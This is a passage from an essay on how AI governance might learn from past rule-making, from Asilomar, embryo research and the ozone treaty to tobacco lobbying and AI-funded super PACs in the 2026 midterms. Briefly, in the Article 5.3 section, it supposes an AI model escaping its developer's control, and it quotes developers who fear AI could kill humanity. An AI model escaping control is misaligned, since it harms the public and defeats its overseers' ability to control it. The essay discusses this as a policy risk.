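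The conference clearly shaped the first federal rules, but it is much less clear that it prevented any accidents. None of the disasters that participants feared has happened, even after the NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, so the research may simply have been safer than people thought.

### Cambridge asks its residents

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded hearing about Harvard University's plan for a special recombinant DNA laboratory. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted a complete ban.

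The council also asked the city manager to appoint a review board. Some people told him to choose supporters and opponents of the research, plus a few neutral citizens. He rejected this idea in a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976) because he thought it would set the members against one another. He also distrusted scientists who regulated experiments in which they had an interest. Instead, he chose residents from different parts of the city, including a nun and a director of a family charity. The city's health commissioner chaired the board.

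The board studied the subject for about four months and recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than the NIH required. The Cambridge City Council turned the recommendations into law in February 1977. Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train all their staff and answer to a new city biohazards committee. The law covered companies as well as universities, so it filled the gap in the federal guidelines. Vellucci's ban failed, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that he then voted for the new law, making the vote unanimous.

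Cambridge Day credits these debates with leading to the city's biotechnology boom. That is hard to prove, since companies also wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the review did not drive the industry away, which scientists might have feared when the council first voted to stop their work.

### Embryo research and the 14-day rule

In 1978 an Englishwoman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Researchers could now study human embryos in a laboratory, and many people wanted to ban this research. In July 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry. Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament, describes its members as coming from a wide range of professions and interests. They included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian.

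The committee's members could not agree on the moral status of an embryo, but most supported allowing research under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a faint line called the primitive streak appears, and after it forms an embryo can no longer normally split into twins. Three members opposed all research on embryos and published their dissent, but their view did not prevail.

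Parliament took six years to decide whether to allow embryo research. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would have stopped it, but the bill's supporters ran out of time to pass it. Scientists then campaigned for the research and set up a voluntary licensing body. In 1990 Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which created a regulator to issue licences and made it a crime to keep an embryo in a laboratory beyond the 14-day limit.

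According to BioEdge, Warnock believed the Act got through Parliament only because it contained a definite number of days. A clear number probably reassured MPs who feared researchers would keep asking for more. But a number was not enough by itself. *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that an official American report had already suggested a 14-day limit in 1979, but the limit never became US law.

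BioNews' *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose?* says the government set up the inquiry to avoid a ban. If so, the inquiry did what the government wanted. It also gave researchers time to make their case, and without that time MPs might well have banned their work in the mid-1980s.

The 14-day limit restricted embryo researchers very little at first, because for decades nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for nearly that long. Now that researchers can, the British regulator has recommended raising the limit to 28 days, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports. AI developers may likewise find it easiest to agree on a limit that none of them is close to reaching, but they should expect to argue about it again when they reach it.

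### How the ozone treaty changed the payoffs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. American consumers began to avoid CFC sprays. In 1977 Congress changed the Clean Air Act so that regulators could not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing, according to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. The US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

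Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cut their use of CFCs by half. They soon strengthened this to a complete phase-out. Governments made the decisions, but they relied on advice from panels of experts, some of whom worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. An engineer who designs refrigerators knows whether a new gas will ruin the compressor, but the engineer's employer may also profit from the answer.

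The Montreal Protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to other chemicals. China and India had refused to join the original treaty and joined only after richer countries agreed to the fund.

The trust threshold shows why these measures mattered. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 10 if both cooperate, 0 if only it does, 12 if only the other does and 4 if neither does. If trade restrictions reduce a country's payoff by 4 when it stays out while the other joins, its payoff for defecting alone falls from 12 to 8. The game becomes a stag hunt with a threshold of two thirds, meaning that the country does better by cooperating if the other is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.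 If a fund also adds 2 to the country's payoff whenever it cooperates, the threshold falls to one third.

Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-damaging chemicals that the 1987 Montreal Protocol controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Few international agreements have had such a clear effect. Some countries had begun to act before 1987, but acting alone they could not have stopped CFC production from moving to other countries.

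### Why did DuPont change its mind?

DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had argued against strict rules for more than a decade. Even in early March 1988, after governments had signed the treaty, it told US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", in a letter quoted in Greenpeace's *Du Pont*. Later that month the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

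DuPont says it responded to rapid advances in the science. The timing gives this some support, because a large scientific review published between the letter and the announcement found that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put more weight on DuPont's economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and researchers had already identified promising substitutes that could earn more. DuPont also faced the threat of new American rules, which on their own would have put it at a disadvantage against foreign producers. A treaty would restrict those producers too and create a worldwide market for the substitutes.

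These explanations are fairly compatible. The new evidence made strict rules more likely, and the substitutes made them affordable. A company with nothing else to sell would have had a much stronger reason to keep doubting the science. Falkner (2005) asks whether companies gained a "pervasive, even hegemonic" influence over ozone policy. DuPont seems to have had less influence than that, since it failed to prevent strict rules, although it was well placed to profit from them.

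The same treaty worked less well for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. Strawberry growers in California said the alternatives were worse or too expensive, and governments allowed exemptions for years after the 2005 deadline for richer countries. The treaty still had its experts, trade rules and fund, so the lack of a good substitute was probably an important reason for the delay.

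### Who runs the internet?

Engineers agree on many of the internet's technical standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone can join its mailing lists, and participants look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. The standards are voluntary, but if a company ignores them, its products may not work with anyone else's. This incentive makes cooperation much easier than in AI safety, where a company can ignore a standard and still sell its product.

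Domain names and network addresses need more central coordination, because two websites cannot use the same name. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, has coordinated them since 1998, at first under a contract with the US government. Other governments disliked American oversight, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the US offered to end its oversight if ICANN's participants could agree on a replacement that did not put governments in charge.

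Engineers, companies, civil society groups and government representatives spent more than two years planning the IANA stewardship transition. The US government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016, and private agreements replaced it. For example, the five regional organisations that distribute network addresses signed a service agreement with ICANN, according to ARIN's *IANA Stewardship Transition Completed* (2016). Internet users noticed no difference, as the planners intended.

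The participants wrote the handover plan, but they were not the main reason that American oversight of ICANN ended. NTIA, the US agency that held the contract, described the handover as the last step in a policy that three administrations had supported. Even so, ICANN's chair, Stephen Crocker, said that it had "validated the multistakeholder model" (ICANN, 2016).

Critics object that an open process favours people who can afford to take part. A volunteer for a consumer group in Kenya probably can't fly to meetings and read hundreds of emails a week, as a large technology company's paid staff can. People who do comment may also have little effect. In 2019 ICANN received more than 3,000 comments on a plan to remove the limit on prices for .org addresses, which many charities use. Nearly all opposed the plan, but ICANN went ahead. Later that year the non-profit group that controlled .org tried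 to sell the business to a private investment firm. ICANN refused its consent in 2020, after California's attorney general objected to the sale.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union has used a broad process for AI itself. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but only outlines many of those duties. The European Commission therefore organised the drafting of a voluntary code of practice to explain how companies could comply.

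Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders from industry, civil society and universities took part in four working groups (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*). They started in September 2024 and commented on a series of drafts. The chairs published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March 2025, and participants had until the end of the month to reply through a survey.

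The drafts changed a great deal. The first required developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third made that optional and kept four risks as compulsory: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The change would have disappointed someone who worried most about bias, though the final version again asked developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when looking beyond those four.

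Campaigners said that large companies had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach". Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages". Nemitz and Oueslati complained that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. The two campaign groups also said that the consultancies that helped with the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025).

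The European Commission says its AI Office made sure all participants had access to information and could contribute meaningfully. This does not quite answer the complaint, because filling in a survey and meeting officials both count as contributing. Some of those meetings had a good reason, since only the developers can say whether a proposed test would work on their models. The Commission could have reduced suspicion by publishing what each company asked for and which changes followed.

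The final code appeared in July 2025, about two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. The copyright chapter contains five measures, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). One is to respect the wishes of website owners who do not want companies to collect their work.

EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* names some of the companies that signed the code. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Companies evidently did not get everything they wanted, since Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

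Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while others have to show it another way. From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 faced no such penalty. It is too early to tell whether the code has made any model safer.

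### What the successful processes had in common

The table separates Asilomar from the Cambridge review, since they dealt with the same technology in very different ways.

| Process | Who took part | Who had little or no say | What enforced the result | What the process achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | Invited scientists and a few lawyers | The public and poorer countries | Conditions on federal research money | The first safety rules, with an unknown effect on accidents |
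| Cambridge review | Residents, who heard from scientists | People outside the city | A city law | Research with extra precautions, which opponents accepted |
| Warnock committee | Members of several professions | Opponents of all research, who had seats but lost | Licences and criminal law | A limit that Parliament could pass |
| Montreal Protocol | Governments, with advice from scientists and industry | Poorer countries, at first | National laws and trade restrictions | An end to almost all CFC production |
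| ICANN handover | Engineers, companies, civil society and governments | People who could not afford to take part | Private contracts | A replacement for American oversight |
| EU code | About 1,000 stakeholders, with 13 experts leading | Groups without direct access to officials, according to critics | The AI Act | Detailed guidance, with an unknown effect on safety |

The processes that worked each dealt with a narrow question. The Warnock committee had a wide remit, but its most important decision was how many days researchers could keep an embryo. The governments in Montreal listed particular chemicals instead of trying to protect the atmosphere in general. "How should society govern AI?" is too broad to settle this way, but a group could decide whether outsiders must test a model before its developer uses it for research.

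A broad group of people can consider a narrow question. Cambridge asked ordinary residents about one kind of experiment. Asilomar's organisers had restricted both the questions and the guest list, and within 18 months the Cambridge city council had reopened the matter.

People also accepted limits more easily when they had a usable alternative. Biologists could use weakened bacteria, and DuPont could sell other chemicals. An AI company that postpones its next model can keep selling the current one, but it has no safer product that does everything the next model would. A long pause may therefore resemble the ban on methyl bromide more than the ban on CFC sprays.

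In most of these cases, a law or government money backed the agreement. The law could come before or after the agreement. The EU passed its Act before the experts wrote the code, while Parliament acted six years after Warnock's committee reported. The internet is a partial exception, because engineers follow technical standards mainly to stay connected. No law backs the White House Accord, and AI companies do not need to follow it to make their products work.

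All of this evidence comes from cases that people remember, mostly because they ended well. Suppose there had been 50 broad processes, 40 of them about a bounded question, and one in five succeeded whether or not the question was bounded. Eight of the ten successes would then have had a bounded question, even though having one made no difference. A fair test would also include the failures, such as the voluntary schemes that companies and campaigners set up together and later abandoned, or the tobacco industry's offers to cooperate with health researchers.

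Comparisons between similar cases suggest that political support and usable alternatives matter, but they reveal little about the value of including more people. Britain and the United States both received a proposal for a 14-day limit on embryo research, but only Britain made it law. The Montreal Protocol covered both CFCs and methyl bromide, and worked better for CFCs, which had better substitutes.

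The best comparison is between the scientists at Asilomar and the residents of Cambridge, who both allowed the research to continue with precautions. After Asilomar, people argued publicly for years about who had the right to decide, but in Cambridge even the mayor, who had wanted a ban, voted for the result.

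## When does opposition work better than partnership?

The residents of Cambridge could bargain with Harvard's biologists because their city council had the power to ban the experiments. Campaigners who accept an invitation from an AI company usually have no such power. Some of them think they would achieve more by refusing, for roughly these reasons:

1. Some companies profit from work that puts other people at risk.
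2. Critics who work with those companies make them look respectable and give them more influence over the rules.
3. Talks and voluntary promises then take the place of binding law.
4. People at risk should therefore organise against the companies.

AI developers profit from risks that fall partly on outsiders such as Hugging Face, though airlines and drug companies do too. It is harder to show that partnership prevents binding laws. Even if it does, organising against the companies might not work any better.

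### What tobacco companies gained from research

In December 1953 the heads of America's largest cigarette companies met at a New York hotel. Scientists had just reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours in mice. A few weeks later the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, the companies promised to cooperate closely with public health officials and to pay for research into smoking and health.

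The tobacco companies' research council spent about $300 million over the next four decades. Much of the work was real science, which made it more useful to the companies because they could point to respected researchers and say the question was still open. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

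In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The industry's money may not have changed anyone's mind, since the companies could have picked researchers who already agreed with them, but it gave those researchers' views more weight in the debate.

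Health officials also tried working with the tobacco industry. From 1968, company scientists helped the US National Cancer Institute look for a less hazardous cigarette. Smokers who switched to low-tar brands often inhaled more deeply or smoked more, and in 2001 the institute found no evidence that changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

The World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco, adopted in 2003, now has more than 180 parties, although the United States never ratified it. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between those interests and public health. The guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, to hold those meetings openly, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements.

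The history of tobacco regulation is strong evidence that an industry can use cooperation to delay regulation, but weaker evidence that AI companies are doing so. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so health officials want to shrink the market, and they can write a good law without the industry's help. Most governments want to keep many uses of AI, and they need developers' knowledge to regulate it. Tobacco executives also denied for decades that their products were dangerous, while the heads of several AI companies publicly warn about the dangers of theirs.

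Governments could still borrow part of Article 5.3 for questions on which a developer's interests clearly conflict with the public's. A developer and a regulator both want to stop a model from escaping, but they are likely to disagree about how much the developer should pay if it does. The regulator could consult the developer's engineers about preventing an escape but exclude the developer's lobbyists from discussions about liability.

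### What 40 joint schemes achieved

Starting in the 1990s, many campaigners stopped protesting outside companies and began writing standards with them for products such as palm oil, coffee, clothing and toys. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examines 40 of the resulting schemes, which together involved more than 10,000 companies. After a decade of interviewing hundreds of people, reading more than 1,500 pages of rules and observing meetings, the researchers concluded that this "grand experiment" had failed to protect human rights.

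They found weaknesses at nearly every stage:

- Almost all the schemes that disclosed who governed them had both companies and civil society groups on their main decision-making body, but only 13% included people from the affected populations.
- Most did not require any unannounced inspections.
- Only one of eight prominent supply-chain schemes required companies to pay workers a living wage by a fixed date.
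- Almost a third had no procedure for complaints. Of the 27 that did, seven published what happened to individual complaints.
- Only five of the 20 oldest schemes had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect in the previous five years.

Campaign groups often had less money than the companies and needed the companies' votes to change anything. MSI Integrity found that the schemes could do good when companies sincerely wanted to improve, but could do little when they didn't. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had no campaigners on its board and had much the same problem.

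The study gives better evidence of how the schemes were built than of their effects. It did not compare factories in a scheme with similar ones outside, and a scheme that never measured its effects might still have had some. The study judged the schemes by whether they protected human rights, but MSI Integrity thinks they work well for learning, building trust and trying out ideas, as long as governments do not treat them as a substitute for law. Only one of the 40 schemes, the Global Network Initiative, was specific to technology.

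Unions in the clothing industry won a stronger agreement. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Unions and clothing brands then signed a safety accord that legally bound the brands, gave the unions half the votes on its steering committee and let them take a brand to arbitration. Two brands later settled such cases, one for more than $2 million. The unions got these terms after a disaster and a public campaign, but the result was a partnership, in which they had more power because they could enforce the agreement.

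### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to bring companies, researchers and campaigners together. Its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) presents fair and safe AI as a responsibility these groups must share.

The digital rights group Access Now joined the Partnership on AI with some reservations. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it called ethical principles only a first step and said that binding safeguards had to follow. It resigned in October 2020, after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes.

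Terah Lyons, who ran the Partnership on AI, replied that it worked closely with technology companies to change their behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. The partnership had also taken some definite positions, such as opposing the use of algorithms to decide who should stay in jail before trial. But it rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a paper, so outsiders would have struggled to tell whether any company had changed its mind.

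Access Now also had reason to leave because it wanted to ban facial recognition that allows mass surveillance, and other members had radically different views. A forum that seeks agreement was unlikely to endorse a ban on something its members sold. A group with such a demand has good reason to campaign elsewhere, but disagreement over a ban is weak evidence about whether the forum could help with less divisive questions.

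Outside pressure had recently achieved more on facial recognition. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the business, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. All three had helped to found the partnership. The timing suggests that the protests mattered, but they were not the only cause. Joy Buolamwini's tests of facial analysis programs had given campaigners evidence that the companies could not easily dismiss.

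### Do radicals help moderates?

A group that resigns or protests may make it easier for others to negotiate, or may discredit them all. In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines called these possibilities positive and negative "radical flank effects". He found that white Americans and institutions gave more money to moderate civil rights organisations in the late 1960s, as more militant groups became prominent. But riots were also breaking out in cities and Congress was passing civil rights laws, so he could not isolate the militants' effect.

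In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Participants read about a moderate animal rights or climate group, and the researchers varied whether another group in its movement was radical. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. Radical aims did not have the same effect.

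In 2020 Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported that people who saw protesters block roads or damage property identified less with the protesters' movement and supported it less. A militant group can therefore make a moderate one more popular while reducing support for itself and perhaps for their common cause.

There is some evidence from outside the laboratory that disruptive protest can increase support for more moderate groups. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's main ring road in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change was small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who had not been exposed to the protest. However, Erica Chenoweth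 and Kurt Schock studied 106 mass non-violent campaigns and found no general benefit from having an armed group on the same side. Armed groups also tended to reduce participation in the peaceful campaign.

None of this research was about AI. The experiments kept the moderate group's description the same, whereas a real group might have to spend weeks condemning its allies, or lose a meeting with a minister because of them. The experiments also measured public opinion of the groups, but an AI company may care more about a regulator or a large customer than about the public, and support for a campaign group does not necessarily turn into votes for a law.

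### How AI funds fought the midterms

AI policy is already openly contested in American elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports candidates who favour light national rules on AI. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates directly. The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

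Its main opponent, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised. Part of the AI industry is therefore opposing another part, and neither side consists simply of people at risk organising against an industry. The campaigners allied with Anthropic are working with one AI company while they fight others.

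The table shows both funds' spending and results, taken from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when the article was published.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
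| Notable defeat | Senator Darline Graham, South Carolina | Alex Bores, New York |

Leading the Future won far more often, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. If a fund backs 48 people who each have a 90% chance of winning, it should expect about 43 winners even if its spending changes no votes. Spending more did not reliably win the hard races. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but he lost the primary in June.

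The attack on Bores also caused a backlash. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman withdrew a planned gift of $25 million. A new group called Guardrails Alliance started that month to oppose the industry's funds. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points, but she lost.

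Democrats' success in November does not clearly show that adversarial politics works. Many of them won after campaigning against technology companies and data centres, and two thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. But Democrats did well across the country, and most of them would probably have benefited from the swing whatever they said about AI. HR NEWS also notes that in polls voters did not yet rank AI among their most important issues. One Republican lobbyist told Miller and colleagues that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it to.

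The two networks had largely stopped competing by then. According to HR NEWS, an analysis by The Intercept found that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future may have feared that its support would hurt candidates, but that wouldn't explain why Public First held back too.

Winning elections also doesn't guarantee the policies a group wants. Some candidates backed by Leading the Future have since called for AI guardrails, and Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, endorsed state AI rules after the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for him. The network can still get much of what it wants by blocking bills, since most laws need 60 votes in the Senate. Supporters of regulation need some of those votes from people they have just campaigned against.

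### Are AI companies asking for rules to protect themselves?

Some AI companies are asking for binding rules, and Amodei wants more regulation, which is awkward for critics of partnership who think the companies fear it. One explanation is regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by keeping new competitors out. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC cited Stigler in the FTC's *Seoul International Competition Forum Remarks* (2025), a year before the AI companies made their appeals. The Indian Express reported that he has since objected to such appeals on the same ground, saying the companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

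Aidan Gomez made the charge in more detail in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which compares the proposals for outside evaluators with the history of credit ratings. In 1975 American regulators gave three rating firms official status without publishing how others could earn it. The firms charged the companies whose debt they rated. In 2000 there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

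This is a good warning about who pays evaluators and how they qualify, but not an argument against evaluation. A government could publish its criteria, let any qualified organisation apply and pay the evaluators from a common fund. Gomez himself says that AI needs guardrails. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wants the public and governments to find the answers in consultation with industry. He also runs a smaller competitor of the companies he criticises, so he has a commercial reason to resist rules that they write.

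David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, proposed a test of the companies' sincerity in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that if they really think their unreleased models are dangerous, they should slow down without asking anyone's permission. If they don't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But in a stag hunt, a sincere company may also keep going because it doubts that its rival will stop. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest solution was "for you to agree not to build it", but the Sherman Act may forbid such an agreement. Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own, which counts somewhat in its favour on Sacks's test.

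People who share this suspicion draw opposite conclusions from it. Sacks and Ferguson use it to argue against the companies' requests. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, dismissed the White House Accord and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", but wants Congress to regulate them. JD Vance said the companies' requests seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", but TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* points out that his scepticism does not settle whether regulation is necessary.

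A rule can suit a large company and still be needed. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes, including the power to keep new products off the market. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, which its rivals called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Leading anti-smoking groups also supported it, evidently because they thought better control of cigarettes was worth some help to Philip Morris.

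Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in 2014 that people diagnose regulatory capture too easily. In their view, a critic has to show what would have served the public, how the rule departs from it, and that the industry worked to cause the difference. For AI, the details of a rule would provide most of this evidence. Suppose every developer had to buy a $20 million audit. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. If the biggest companies had lobbied to include small developers of harmless models, capture would be a reasonable diagnosis. That diagnosis would be much less convincing if the rule covered only dangerous models and required its supporters to delay their own releases.

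A company's position on liability is another useful sign. Times Leader's *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* suggests that regulation could protect companies from paying when their AI agents cause damage. A company that asks for safety tests and accepts liability is giving up more than one that wants to be excused from liability if it passes them.

### What outsiders would lose by fighting

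Outsiders need to know about a danger to oppose it, as supporters of partnership point out, but the tobacco case shows that they can get this information without cooperation. In the 1990s a paralegal secretly copied thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson's files, and lawsuits later forced the industry to publish millions more. But those documents came out about 40 years after the Frank Statement. A developer may replace an AI model within months, so a court order could come far too late to affect the model's release.

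Anthropic chose to give METR's researchers access, and without it METR would not have learned that the company's progress had sped up. A law could require every frontier developer to give outside researchers such access. The need for information is therefore a good argument for access, but campaigners can demand it without being friendly with a company.

Hostility may also weaken cautious people inside the companies. If campaigners attack a company just as harshly after it delays a model, the manager who argued for the delay can't point to any benefit from it. This is plausible, but the episode with Brockman's donation suggests open conflict can also strengthen insiders. OpenAI employees objected after the fight over Bores had made their president's political spending public. Outside attention may have increased their influence, and their objections may have helped the campaign.

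Some developers also say they fear the same disaster as everyone else. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Their fear makes it wrong to treat them like the tobacco executives who hid what they knew, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An engineer who fears extinction may still build a more powerful model because he thinks a rival would build a worse one, and the public has not agreed to that risk.

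### Opposing conduct without making enemies

Campaigners can oppose what a company does without treating everyone who works there as an enemy. The difference affects how well pressure works. Suppose a campaign costs a company 8 in lost sales and staff, and the reform campaigners want would cost it 5. If they stop once the company reforms, it saves 3 by reforming. If they think its leaders are villains and carry on after it reforms, its losses rise from 8 to 13, so it has no reason to change.

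Partners who will never leave have the opposite problem, because a company loses nothing by ignoring them. Access Now avoided both mistakes when it stated its objections, left the Partnership on AI, and wished it well.

Treating the other side as enemies would also make campaigners worse at judging offers. The experiments on reactive devaluation suggest campaigners would think less of a good safety rule if an AI company proposed it, and might help defeat a rule they had wanted for years. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, won a seat in Congress in November with help from a fund that Anthropic supports. A campaigner could work with Anthropic to get a similar bill through Congress and still oppose the company publicly if it tried to control what evaluators publish.
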